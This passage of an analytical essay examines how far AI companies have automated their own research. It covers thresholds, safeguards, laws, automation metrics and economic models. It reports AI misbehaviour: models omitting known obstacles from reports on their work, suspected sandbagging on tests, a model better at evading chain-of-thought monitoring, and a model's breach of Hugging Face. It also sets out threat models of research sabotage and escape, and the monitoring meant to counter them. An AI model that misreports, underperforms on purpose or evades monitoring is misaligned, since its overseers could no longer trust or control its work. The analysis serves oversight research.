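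| MLE-Bench Revised | Secondary | Build a machine learning model from competition data and compete with reference solutions |

The last two are versions of public benchmarks. The debugging test is more distinctive because it uses real failures from the company's own research, and diagnosing failed runs takes up much of a research engineer's time. But in all five tests, someone else has chosen the problem and defined success. That suits a threshold that compares the model with an engineer's assistance. High scores would be much weaker evidence that a model had reached the Critical level, where an agent would also have to choose what to investigate, as a scientist does.

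The tests also don't measure what the High threshold describes, which is a model's impact on every researcher at OpenAI. A model's score on a kernel task doesn't show how much more those researchers get done. thezvi thinks five tests are too few to give a great picture, but good enough when combined with experience using the model inside the company. That seems right, though outsiders can't check that experience.

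The result that most impressed thezvi was a "huge jump" on NanoGPT, which thezvi takes as a sign of how quickly AI can go from slightly helpful to very helpful at a task. If progress can be that quick, a developer that waits for scores to approach a threshold before preparing safeguards may have only one model generation to prepare them.

### Why Astra crossed and Sol did not

Astra and Sol are probably more alike than their different ratings suggest. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that Sol scored within half a point of Astra on FrontierCode 2.0, a coding test from the company Cognition, at about a fifth of the cost. According to thezvi, the two were also very close on OpenAI's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, but differed substantially on several other tests.

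Many of OpenAI's employees use Sol as their default model for both technical and other tasks. This makes a threshold that refers to impact harder to apply, because a cheap model that most researchers use all day could contribute more to the company's research than a stronger one that they save for hard problems. Sol may still fall short of a mid-career engineer, as OpenAI concluded, but capability tests can't show which model has more effect on the pace of work.

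A test can also underestimate a model's ability. OpenAI reported that Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being evaluated than the earlier GPT-6 Astra did. Thezvi suspects the new model of sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming, on some biology tests. That is speculation, and nothing similar has been shown for the self-improvement tests. Under its framework, OpenAI should respond to a risk of sandbagging by finding a way around it or rating the model by a cautious upper estimate of its ability.

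Independent evaluators could check whether OpenAI set its threshold in the right place. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* notes that the system card for the earlier GPT-5.5 included outside evaluations of biological and cyber risks but none of self-improvement. It argues that independent bodies should decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, because the developer has a strong commercial interest in continuing.

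Outside testing can find improvements that a developer's own tests don't show. In biology, OpenAI's tests suggested that GPT-6.2 had progressed little since GPT-6 Astra, while an outside group, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. But an outside evaluator of self-improvement would need unusual access, because two of the five tests use OpenAI's failed experiments or its own chip, and evidence about the model's impact comes from watching the company's researchers at work.

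### The safeguards that followed

The system card describes two ways a research agent could cause serious harm. In the first, the agent corrupts research that people rely on later. It might change the results of an evaluation, produce unsuitable training data, add a vulnerability to research software or give a misleading account of an experiment. Any of these could look like ordinary work and do no immediate damage, but still weaken the safety measures for future models. In the second, the agent obtains passwords or model weights and starts operating without authorisation.

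One of Astra's known faults bears directly on the first danger. Both GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting on their work. A researcher who reads such a report may trust a result that should have been rerun. This can happen without the model having any hidden aim, and OpenAI was still investigating the cause when it released the models.

Before extending Astra's internal use in Codex, OpenAI checked the model's behaviour and improved the isolation of its research environments, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). It also built Control Room, a central system that monitors the models and can stop them.

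The day after the release, OpenAI published safeguards for models in research, internal deployment and external deployment. OpenAI trains its models in environments without an internet connection, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway, the work stops automatically. For research jobs, OpenAI can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

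The self-improvement rating was not the only reason for these safeguards. OpenAI had already introduced stricter isolation, encrypted its checkpoints (saved copies of a model), and begun monitoring everything its agents did when it released GPT-6 Astra in September. It also required that model to pass an alignment evaluation before internal use. Those measures followed concerns about cyberattacks, including a breach of the AI company Hugging Face by an unreleased OpenAI model. Largely the same measures protect against both a hacker's agent and an unreliable research agent.

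The new monitoring also has a computing overhead of about 20%, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. A company whose research is limited by compute would therefore lose some of the speed it gained from automation.

Stopping an agent quickly helps if it has escaped onto the internet, but does little about corrupted research, because someone first has to notice the problem. OpenAI relies partly on reading a model's chain of thought to detect such problems, and it found that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading this monitoring in some tests. Thezvi expects chain-of-thought monitoring to lose its value where it matters most, but accepts that monitors that see both a model's reasoning and its actions could still catch some attempts at sabotage or escape.

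OpenAI has not reported a Critical rating for self-improvement, but it has dealt with a similar situation in cybersecurity. In August 2026, after determining that Astra might have reached the Critical cyber level, it paused some training and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. It restarted that run on 28 August, once new safety and security requirements were in place, but kept some smaller experiments on hold. The pause shows that OpenAI will delay valuable work over a threshold, and that the company itself decides when the safeguards are good enough.

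### Anthropic's twofold criterion

For Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic found no sustained twofold acceleration due to AI. This is consistent with OpenAI's High rating for Astra, even if the two models are about equally good at research, because the ratings measure different things. Company A, in the example above, would meet OpenAI's High level but not Anthropic's criterion. The ratings therefore can't be used to rank the models.

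Anthropic's criterion is closer to what forecasters want to know, but it is hard to apply. Suppose a company's models improve twice as fast this year as last year. The company may also have doubled its computing power, hired researchers from a rival or copied a method that others had already found. To attribute the acceleration to AI, the company would have to estimate how fast its models would have improved with the same chips and staff but without AI help.

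Even a clear change in the trend may not be due to automation alone. Anthropic's models used to trail OpenAI's on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and thezvi suggests that a change in Anthropic's trend line may partly reflect the company catching up in abilities and resources and shifting its focus. If so, a rise in the index would overstate the effect of automation. Conversely, a steady trend could hide AI's contribution if progress would otherwise have slowed.

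METR was right to object, in response to Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, that research could speed up substantially before anyone had fully automated it. Company B runs 2.5 times as fast even though people still do 60 hours of work on every project. Evidence that a model can't replace the company's researchers would therefore not rule out a dangerous acceleration there.

Asking directly whether progress has doubled in speed answers much of that criticism, because a company can cross that threshold while many researchers are still at work. But the company could still detect the change late. If Anthropic needed six months to be sure that a doubling was sustained, it would already have made a year's progress at the old rate. To get an earlier warning, it would have to measure what its models can do and how its staff use them.

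### What the laws require

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the safety duties in the EU's AI Act. It names four risks that developers of the most capable models must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The code lists automated AI research as a capability to consider when looking for risks, not as a separate risk, and mentions AI systems that create or improve other AI systems as one possible source of loss of control.

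The developers then define their own risk tiers. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has tiers under the same four headings but no separate tier for AI research. The ability that earned Astra a High rating in the Preparedness Framework would therefore have to fall under loss of control in the governance framework.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework that explains how they set and apply thresholds for catastrophic risk, and they face a fine of up to $1 million if they don't follow it. This gives voluntary commitments some legal force, but a company can still change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons.

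The law also covers models used only inside a company, where most AI research automation takes place. Large developers must send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. They must also address the risk that a model will get around the company's oversight. The public doesn't automatically see the summaries. The law defines catastrophic risk by the resulting harm, which must be more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. Doubling the pace of AI research would not by itself meet that definition, nor would handing a whole research team's work to agents.

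New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, largely follows California's approach but sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting safety incidents. Neither state requires developers to slow down at a given level of research automation or to publish how much AI has accelerated their research. A developer could comply with either law without setting a threshold for AI research, as long as it dealt properly with the catastrophic risks that law defines.

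### OpenAI's proposals for shared rules

OpenAI has called for international standards defining what counts as good evidence and how rigorous safeguards have to be. In September 2026 it wrote that fully autonomous recursive self-improvement "is not happening today" and that nobody should pursue it until it can be done safely. It added that any decision to pursue it should depend on preserving human control and on informed democratic choices, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*.

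*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes a later proposal that goes further. OpenAI wants to limit how far future systems may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each limit, and the limits would rise as confidence in safety grew. The first check would be on how well people can monitor a model.

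OpenAI argues that a company that holds back alone can fall behind its competitors. Shared rules would reduce that disadvantage and remove the excuse that a rival has already released something similar. But the proposal doesn't specify where the first threshold should be or what a developer would have to do to pass the check. Critics found the same gaps in OpenAI's own Critical level.

OpenAI also released a record of its models' perplexity to give the industry a common measure. Perplexity falls as a model gets better at predicting text. A perplexity of 10 means that, on average, the model is as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. Developers' figures would be comparable only if they tested their models on the same text and counted the pieces in the same way.

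If every frontier developer had to disclose such figures, outsiders could see a sharp acceleration without waiting for a company to announce one. They would still need records of each company's computing power, staffing and use of AI to work out whether automation had caused it.

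## How much of the work inside AI companies is automated

Outsiders can't tell how close a company is to its own thresholds without knowing how its staff use AI. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began publishing figures on this, including the share of work AI does, the amount of code engineers produce and the hours agents run. None of these figures measures how fast the companies' research is advancing.

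### How Anthropic rates its work

Anthropic's automation index sorts the company's AI research by how much of it Claude does, using Epoch AI's scale from 0 to 5. At level 4, which Anthropic calls "leads", Claude does most of a task while a person supervises. Anthropic estimated that under 1% of its work was at that level in February 2026 and 26% in August.

According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, more than 90% of the work in August was at the level Anthropic calls "collaborates" or higher. "Collaborates" is presumably level 3, so a person probably still made the decisions and assembled the pieces for most of the work.

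The rise to 26% may exaggerate how much Claude's role grew. Suppose Claude did 45% of each of a hundred similar tasks in February and 55% in August. If "most" means more than half, all hundred tasks would move up to level 4, although Claude's share of each grew by only ten percentage points. Real tasks vary, so the change would be less abrupt, but a small increase in Claude's role could still cause a large increase in the share of tasks above a cut-off. Publishing the share of tasks at every level would help show how much its role grew.

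Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, which let it rate far more work than people could read. But a Claude model may misjudge Claude's work in ways that another judge would not. Anthropic could test this by having people rate a random sample without seeing the model's ratings.

The index also doesn't measure how well the supervisor understands the work. A researcher counts as supervising whether they study every line or approve the result because the tests passed.

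### Code shares and the staff poll

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared codebase in May 2026. The Decoder reports that the share would exceed 90% if scripts and experimental code counted. Before the coding agent Claude Code launched in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. Chan and colleagues reported early in 2026 that AI wrote 50% of Google's new code, and *Comprehension Audits* later put the share at 75% or more for Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

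Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The amount of code merged per engineer had been flat for four years. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude became able to run code as well as suggest it, and rose faster in 2026, when models could work alone for longer. The timing strongly suggests that AI caused most of the increase. But Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

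In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams. It asked how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview compared with having no AI model, on projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, but finds it plausible that many of its technical staff do their core work several times faster.

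Anthropic also measures the share of Claude Code sessions that succeed. On the most open-ended tasks, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer should look like, that share reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. A Claude model judges each session and counts it as a success only if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. The mix of tasks changes from month to month, so the rate could rise without any change in the model if staff learn which jobs Claude handles well and give it more of them.

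### OpenAI's snapshot of its research organisation

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) covers everyone in the company's research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. At the start of the year, the median member made modest use of coding agents. By mid-August, the median member was using more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges outside developers, and a member at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000.

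Until June, agents ran for less total time than people worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays, or about 25 hours, for every human workday. One researcher could reach that by running four agents for a little over six hours each. As eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, the figure adds up running time and does not mean that each researcher has gained three colleagues. Two agents that try the same failed idea for an hour add two hours to the total.

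The number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI rose through 2026, and in August it was the highest since the company began counting in January 2025. The rise coincided with wider use of Codex, but OpenAI notes that its computing power has also grown significantly since 2025, so the count alone doesn't show how much of the rise is due to agents.

OpenAI sorted its agents' output by the six phases in Epoch AI's inventory of research tasks. In January, the agents mostly wrote code for research and infrastructure. By August, their output had grown in every category, notably in technical help and in monitoring training runs. High-level planning was still a very small fraction of the output.

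OpenAI measured output in tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. This measure understates the importance of planning, since a decision to drop a project may take one paragraph while the project's code takes thousands of lines. A low share of tokens doesn't prove that agents have little influence over plans. Better evidence is OpenAI's statement that people still set priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up a system.

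The growth in technical help is also visible elsewhere in the company. Researchers now post fewer questions in one of the main internal channels for technical support, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where those questions have moved. Attendance fell at several teams' office hours for researchers with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them. This evidence is limited but good, because researchers had no reason to stop asking for help unless they were getting it elsewhere.

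In OpenAI's data, agents' success rate rose between January and July for tasks of several lengths. OpenAI had an AI system classify the sessions and left out those with an uncertain outcome. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI counts a task as a success even if a person had to intervene, whereas Anthropic's measure excludes sessions that needed correction, so the two companies' success rates can't be compared.

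By its own measurements, OpenAI reached its goal of an "automated research intern" in September. It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition sets no minimum success rate or limit on human direction, so an agent could qualify whether it completes a three-day task with no corrections or with five. The name is fair because human interns also need help, but the milestone is too loose to show how much work the system saves researchers.

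### Why more output is not the same as faster research

When code takes less effort to write, engineers also write code they would otherwise have skipped. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes at Anthropic that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years, but Anthropic says it wouldn't have been done without Claude. The fixes benefit users, who now get fewer errors, but counting them as four years of labour saved would exaggerate their value.

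Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, has tried to estimate from Anthropic's code output how much more its researchers get done. Part of his reasoning uses a version of Amdahl's law in which work other than coding is a strict bottleneck. If engineers spend half their time coding, and every project needs coding and other work in the same proportion, then reducing coding time to zero would let them finish only twice as many projects and write only twice as much code.

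If engineers still did the same mix of work and only the coding got faster, an eightfold rise in code would mean that coding had taken up at least seven eighths of their time. More likely, engineers now produce much more code for each hour they spend thinking. Some of that code will be tools, tests and clean-up that weren't worth writing before, so the average line is probably worth less. Kwa says that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

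Human code review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic, and the company now has Claude read every proposed change before it enters the codebase. Anthropic tested this reviewer on old code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. That is a useful gain, since the checks in place at the time had missed all of those bugs, but most would still have got through.

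Outsiders can see a similar strain in public projects. *Comprehension Audits* finds that leading open-source AI projects produce more code than before, while human reviewers write fewer comments per line. This comment rate is far lower for accounts that run fleets of automated agents. Fewer comments could mean that the code has improved or that reviewers are skimming.

### Testing what people say about their own speed

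In 2025 METR ran a trial with software developers, randomly choosing the tasks on which they could use AI tools. METR reported that tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers thought it was making them faster.

METR also gave an agent a small set of tasks from the trial. The agent's code often passed all the automatic tests but very rarely passed a manual review. Developers could easily have felt nearly finished when most of the checking and repair was still to come.

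The trial tested tools from early 2025 in one setting, so it is weak evidence of how fast Anthropic's staff work with far better models. It is more useful as a reason for caution about the staff poll, which relied on the kind of estimate that the developers got wrong.

METR's follow-up study (METR, 2026) had a new problem, because between 30% and 50% of developers said they had kept some tasks out of it to avoid doing them without AI. Suppose a developer's tasks all take equally long without AI, and AI halves the time for half of them and makes no difference to the rest. AI then saves 25% of the developer's time, but if the developer submitted only the tasks that AI doesn't speed up, it would appear to save none.

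METR therefore regards its new estimate as a likely lower bound, and thinks the estimate also leaves out the most enthusiastic users of AI. Only a minority of tasks seem to have been affected, which limits the error. But the problem will grow as fewer people agree to work without AI, and controlled trials of this design may soon be impractical for the workers who matter most.

Surveys are easier to run than trials, but they rely on people's own estimates, which can be wrong. In a survey published in May 2026 (METR 2026), respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they had their organization's 2025 trial in mind. An early look at some respondents' public work suggested that the highest estimates were too high.

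METR (2026) made similar criticisms of an Anthropic staff survey on the use of models in its review of the company's February 2026 risk report. It found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. It objected to the number of people asked and to the wording and coarseness of the questions, and said that well-calibrated answers are difficult to get.

Even an accurate figure for staff productivity would not show how much AI speeds up research. According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace of progress through staff productivity would require a gain about ten times larger than it had observed, or roughly 40-fold. Redwood's own guess is that researchers working about five times as fast would be enough. Given these estimates, a fourfold gain reported in a staff poll could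 mean that AI was close to doubling the pace of progress or far from it.

### METR's look inside Anthropic

The most thorough outside check is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November. A small METR team spent 11 weeks on it. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the team examined performance data for released and unreleased models, reviewed records of training compute, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees.

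In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees with access to the most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. That was double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, partly because people had put little effort into them, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR itself concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It tentatively estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

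METR's interviews also support a cautious reading of the automation index. Anthropic staff said AI contributed to research mainly as an assistant rather than fully autonomously, although METR saw signs that autonomous work would soon play a larger part.

The twofold estimate is uncertain. It is based on benchmark scores, which mostly reflect tasks with clear answers. Lorica notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. The earlier period may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more exceptional than it is.

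Anthropic redacted parts of the report, including most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could disclose that there were redactions, but could not publish what was removed. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that revealing what drives the speed-up would help others go faster.

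That reason is plausible, but it means the public has to trust METR's judgement. METR has some independence. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, it is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies it evaluates, though they give it access to their models. It also published conclusions that were awkward for Anthropic, including that the company's public risk report from August "overall understates" the acceleration at the time.

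METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, saying that Anthropic appears to have crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration (quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

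METR's central estimates leave it unclear whether Anthropic has met its criterion, which is a doubling of the pace due to AI. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times its earlier level. The uncertainty is much larger than the difference between 1.8 and 2, so the figures can't show whether Anthropic has met the criterion.

### What outsiders could check

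Few of the companies' figures can be verified from public information. An auditor with access could check most of them, though some would take much more judgement than others:

| Published figure | What an auditor would need |
|---|---|
| Share of merged code that Claude wrote | The code records and the rule for deciding who wrote a line |
| Agent-workdays per human workday | Logs of agent activity and an estimate of staff hours |
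| Experiments per researcher | Experiment records, with the compute each one used |
| Share of work that Claude leads | A random sample of tasks for people to rate again |
| Success and intervention rates | A random sample of sessions for people to grade again |
| Staff estimates of their own output | The exact question, the response rate and a controlled trial for comparison |

The simple counts at the top would be the easiest to confirm, but they are the least informative about research. OpenAI says of its own data that the amount of code is easy to gather but hard to interpret.

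Chan and colleagues propose a wider set of metrics, on the principle that each has weaknesses that others can offset. They can be grouped by the kind of evidence they provide:

| Type | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Ability | Scores on research tasks; randomised trials that compare people and AI |
| Use | Staff surveys; AI's role in high-stakes decisions; how researchers spend their time |
| Resources | Number of researchers; how the company divides its compute; capital's share of research spending |
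| Oversight | Lists of what AI systems may do without permission; defects that got past review; attempts by AI systems to subvert research; tests of whether oversight would catch such attempts |

Capital's share is the part of the research budget spent on things such as chips instead of wages. It should rise as AI replaces labour, but it would also rise if chips became more expensive. The number of researchers would help to tell these causes apart. If spending on chips rose while a company kept hiring, replacement would be a less likely explanation than if the company had stopped hiring.

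Outsiders can already use public sources to estimate how many researchers AI companies have and how the companies divide their compute. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report more sensitive figures to governments in confidence, perhaps to be published as industry-wide totals.

OpenAI has published one piece of the compute data. In August it restricted research on GPT-6 Astra for security reasons, and over the following week the number of chips assigned to reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59.2%. Researchers moved about 85% of the freed chips to work on other models, so total compute figures alone would not have revealed the change.

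### Measuring the oversight gap

The oversight metrics are meant to track the oversight gap, which is how far oversight falls short of what the research needs. Chan and colleagues define oversight as understanding the research process and using that understanding to control it. They also distinguish the oversight a company could carry out from the oversight it actually carries out.

Suppose a team's weekly output needs 100 hours of review. Its reviewers have 80 hours available but spend only 60 because of a deadline. This leaves a gap of 40 hours, which the team could have cut to 20. If agents then triple the output and reviewers still spend 60 hours, the gap grows to 240 hours. Automated reviewers could close some of it, and more reliable agents would need less review.

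Review hours measure only part of the problem, because a reviewer can spend an hour on code without understanding it. Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher quoted in *Comprehension Audits*, wrote that he would "barely look at raw code anymore", and that researchers were losing the ability and the will to take ownership of models' work. OpenAI's intervention rate is the closest published proxy for researchers' understanding, but a researcher may intervene because she has spotted a flaw in the method or only because the program crashed.

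Anthropic and OpenAI have also not said at what value of these metrics they would limit their use of AI. Anthropic has a threshold for the pace of progress, but none for the share of work that Claude leads. It could report a share of 26%, then 50%, then 80%, without having committed to do anything different at any of those levels.

### Comprehension audits

*Comprehension Audits*, a proposal from October 2026, would make human understanding the condition for continuing. Independent auditors would choose a piece of research, such as a change to a training recipe, and question the people responsible for it at short notice. The meeting would last perhaps 90 minutes and resemble a thesis defense. The people questioned could use AI tools to find and display their work, but not to answer the questions.

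Somebody on the team would have to understand thoroughly the design, how the software behaves, and why the team made its main decisions. The team would need to know the findings well, but nobody would have to explain a model's inner workings beyond what the field understands. If the team failed, the company would have to pause the release of every system that depended on the work, including for internal use, until the team fixed the problem. Repeated failures would bring wider restrictions.

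A company would need to audit only a sample. If a fraction *p* of its projects would fail and the auditors pick *n* at random, the chance of finding at least one failure is

*1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

If a quarter of projects would fail an audit, 17 audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one that fails. If only 5% would fail, the same chance takes 90 audits. Unless the auditors have good clues about where to look, the method is much better at detecting a general loss of understanding than at finding the one badly understood project that causes an accident.

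The audits would take little effort compared with the research they cover. A three-month pilot with 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of the company's, not counting the time auditors need to learn how the company works. But the grading rules have not been tested in practice. Auditors would also have to judge what a team understood when it approved its agents' work, which is hard to establish afterwards, partly because the team could study the work just before the audit meeting.

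An audit also can't show that a well-understood system is safe. Meeting the standard may slow down a company that depends on agents for speed, because its researchers would have to use some of the time they had saved to learn what the agents did. Anthropic and OpenAI have both agreed to let outside evaluators work inside the company, which would give auditors much of the access they need, but neither commitment includes testing what the staff understand.

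## Does automating research make AI progress faster?

Anthropic and OpenAI have shown that agents do a growing share of their research, but the companies' figures leave open whether their models improve any faster as a result. The argument that they do has three premises:

1. AI systems can do most of the tasks in AI research.
2. When they do, the amount of research effort multiplies.
3. More effort makes AI progress faster even if computing power stays the same.

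The condition about computing power matters because more chips speed up progress whether people or AI agents do the research. Chip factories take years to expand, while a company can give more work to agents within days. If research speeds up only as fast as chips arrive, automation will save companies a lot in wages without changing the pace much.

### How many of the tasks AI can do

The case that automating research speeds up AI progress is already good for tasks with a clear score. In October 2026 researchers published RSI Arena, in which an agent gets a base model and a budget for experiments and must train a working assistant. According to therandomarchivist's personal newsletter, in *2027*, all ten agents succeeded. The best, GPT-6 Astra, closed a median of 76% of the gap between the base model and a reference model trained to follow instructions.

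But much of a researcher's work can't be scored. Epoch AI contrasts fine-tuning a small model with coordinating five projects at once, across a million lines of code and without a clear criterion of success. The agents in the shadow evaluations handled the engineering but failed at the research. Agents may therefore be able to do most of a researcher's tasks but not the few that decide whether a project succeeds.

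Some evidence suggests that models are getting better at those tasks too. TasteVal is a benchmark of research judgement, including which experiments are worth running. therandomarchivist reports that performance on it has recently doubled about every three months when measured by experimental compute, but every 14.6 months when measured by the quality of the final result at a fixed budget. Over a year, those rates would produce a 16-fold gain and a 1.8-fold gain, respectively. The slower figure is the better guide here, because a developer with a fixed stock of chips cares about the result it gets from them.

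Another reply is that the argument doesn't need such a strong premise, because research can speed up even when AI only assists people. METR's interviews suggest this has happened at Anthropic.

Benjamin Todd, whom thezvi quotes, extended the trend in Anthropic's automation index and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. The projection assumes that the remaining tasks will be as easy to automate as the ones Claude has already taken over, but they will be harder if companies automate the easy tasks first.

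### What the remaining tasks do to the speed-up

Suppose AI systems take over 80% of the work in a typical project, measured in researchers' hours, and do it instantly. People still have to do the other 20%, so they can finish at most five projects in the time that one used to take. If AI does a fraction *p* of the work *s* times as fast as people, Amdahl's law gives

*speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)*

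With *p* at 80% and *s* at 4, the project runs 2.5 times as fast. Raising *s* to 10 gives about 3.6, and no value of *s* gives more than 5. Reducing the human share is the only way to raise that limit:

| Share of the work AI does | Greatest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times |
| 80% | 5 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 95% | 20 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

A company has to automate half of its research work to double its research speed for the first time. At 90%, automating another five percentage points doubles it again. This is why people can look at the same automation figures and expect very different outcomes. A company that gets stuck at 80% makes a large but limited gain, while one that keeps going sees most of its acceleration at the end.

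The remaining work will probably include choosing questions and judging results. This work becomes more important as AI takes over everything else, because it takes up all of the researchers' time. The total hours it requires may also grow, since five times as many experiments produce five times as many results to interpret, and some will be wrong in ways that take an expert to notice. If judging took up half of the original 20%, and the hours spent judging each project doubled because agents' reports needed more checking, the human share would be 30% of the old total and the ceiling on the speedup would fall to 3.3.

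But better AI models can take over some of the judging. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) builds this into an economic model. In the model, each 1% improvement in AI technology increases the amount of research that AI can do with a given amount of computing power and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. A number called *μ* gives the size of the second effect. If *μ* is 0.5, doubling the level of technology would cut a human-only share of 20% to about 14% (20% × 2^−0.5), and the ceiling in the simple calculation above would rise from 5 to about 7. If *μ* is zero, the first effect only brings the company closer to the old ceiling.

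Nobody has a good estimate of *μ*. Progress on TasteVal suggests it is above zero, though models that choose well among experiments within a problem may still choose the wrong problem.

### Many agents are not many researchers

Even on the tasks that AI can do, a thousand agents don't supply a thousand researchers' worth of effort, because they may all try the same thing. Anthropic's alignment agents tended to do this when nobody gave them different starting points. Economists model this duplication with a "stepping-on-toes" parameter, usually written *λ*, and assume that the rate of progress is proportional to effort raised to the power *λ*. If *λ* is 0.5, a company needs four times the effort to double its pace.

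According to therandomarchivist, about 30,000 research and engineering agents were active at once on Anthropic's main internal platform in August. METR estimates that the company's pace two months later was about twice the earlier rate. These figures show that the number of agents is a poor measure of research speed, but they don't give a value for *λ*, since most of those agents were presumably doing small jobs.

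The gain from AI is better compared to people working faster than to having more people, because one person working four times as fast doesn't duplicate any work. Redwood Research uses this comparison to interpret the fourfold gain in Anthropic's staff poll strictly. On that reading, Anthropic would be equally willing to keep its AI systems or to give them up for technical staff who did everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. Redwood considers it very unlikely that Anthropic's models are that valuable.

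Kwa derives a smaller multiplier from the eightfold rise in merged code. If each line is as good and as concise as before, every model he tried implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's effective output. That condition probably doesn't hold, but a multiplier close to one would still be surprising. It is harder to estimate how much a multiplier of two, or even two hundred, would help a company that has no more chips than before.

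### The compute bottleneck

A researcher with a good idea still has to test it, and the test uses chips. If a company already has more promising ideas than it can test, additional researchers will mostly lengthen the queue. Economists describe this with a production function, a formula for the output that a given combination of inputs produces. A common one combines experiment compute *K* and research labour *L*, whether human or AI:

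*output = (a K^ρ + (1 − a) L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ*

The weight *a* sets the relative importance of compute. The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If *σ* is 0.5 and labour becomes 10% cheaper relative to compute, a company minimising its costs will use about 5% more labour per unit of compute. The inputs are complements, like cooks and ovens, when *σ* is below 1, and substitutes when it is above 1.

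With equal weights and an elasticity of 0.5, the formula becomes

*output = 1 / (0.5/K + 0.5/L)*

One unit of each input gives an output of 1. If labour grows without limit, 0.5/*L* shrinks to nothing and output approaches 1/0.5 = 2. A billion tireless AI researchers would double the output of research and could never do more, unless somebody bought chips. The table keeps compute at one unit and shows what extra labour does at three elasticities:

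| Units of labour | Output if σ = 0.5 | Output if σ = 1 | Output if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 3.16 | 4.33 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30.25 |
| Unlimited | 2 | No limit | No limit |

The columns barely differ when labour doubles, so ordinary changes in staffing provide very little evidence about what would happen if labour grew a hundredfold, which is the case that matters.

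The ceiling can also be high when the elasticity is below 1. With equal weights on labour and compute, it is 2 at an elasticity of 0.5, but 16 at 0.8 and 512 at 0.9. A limit of 512 would hardly constrain a company in practice. Showing that labour and compute are complements therefore doesn't establish that compute will stop an acceleration any time soon.

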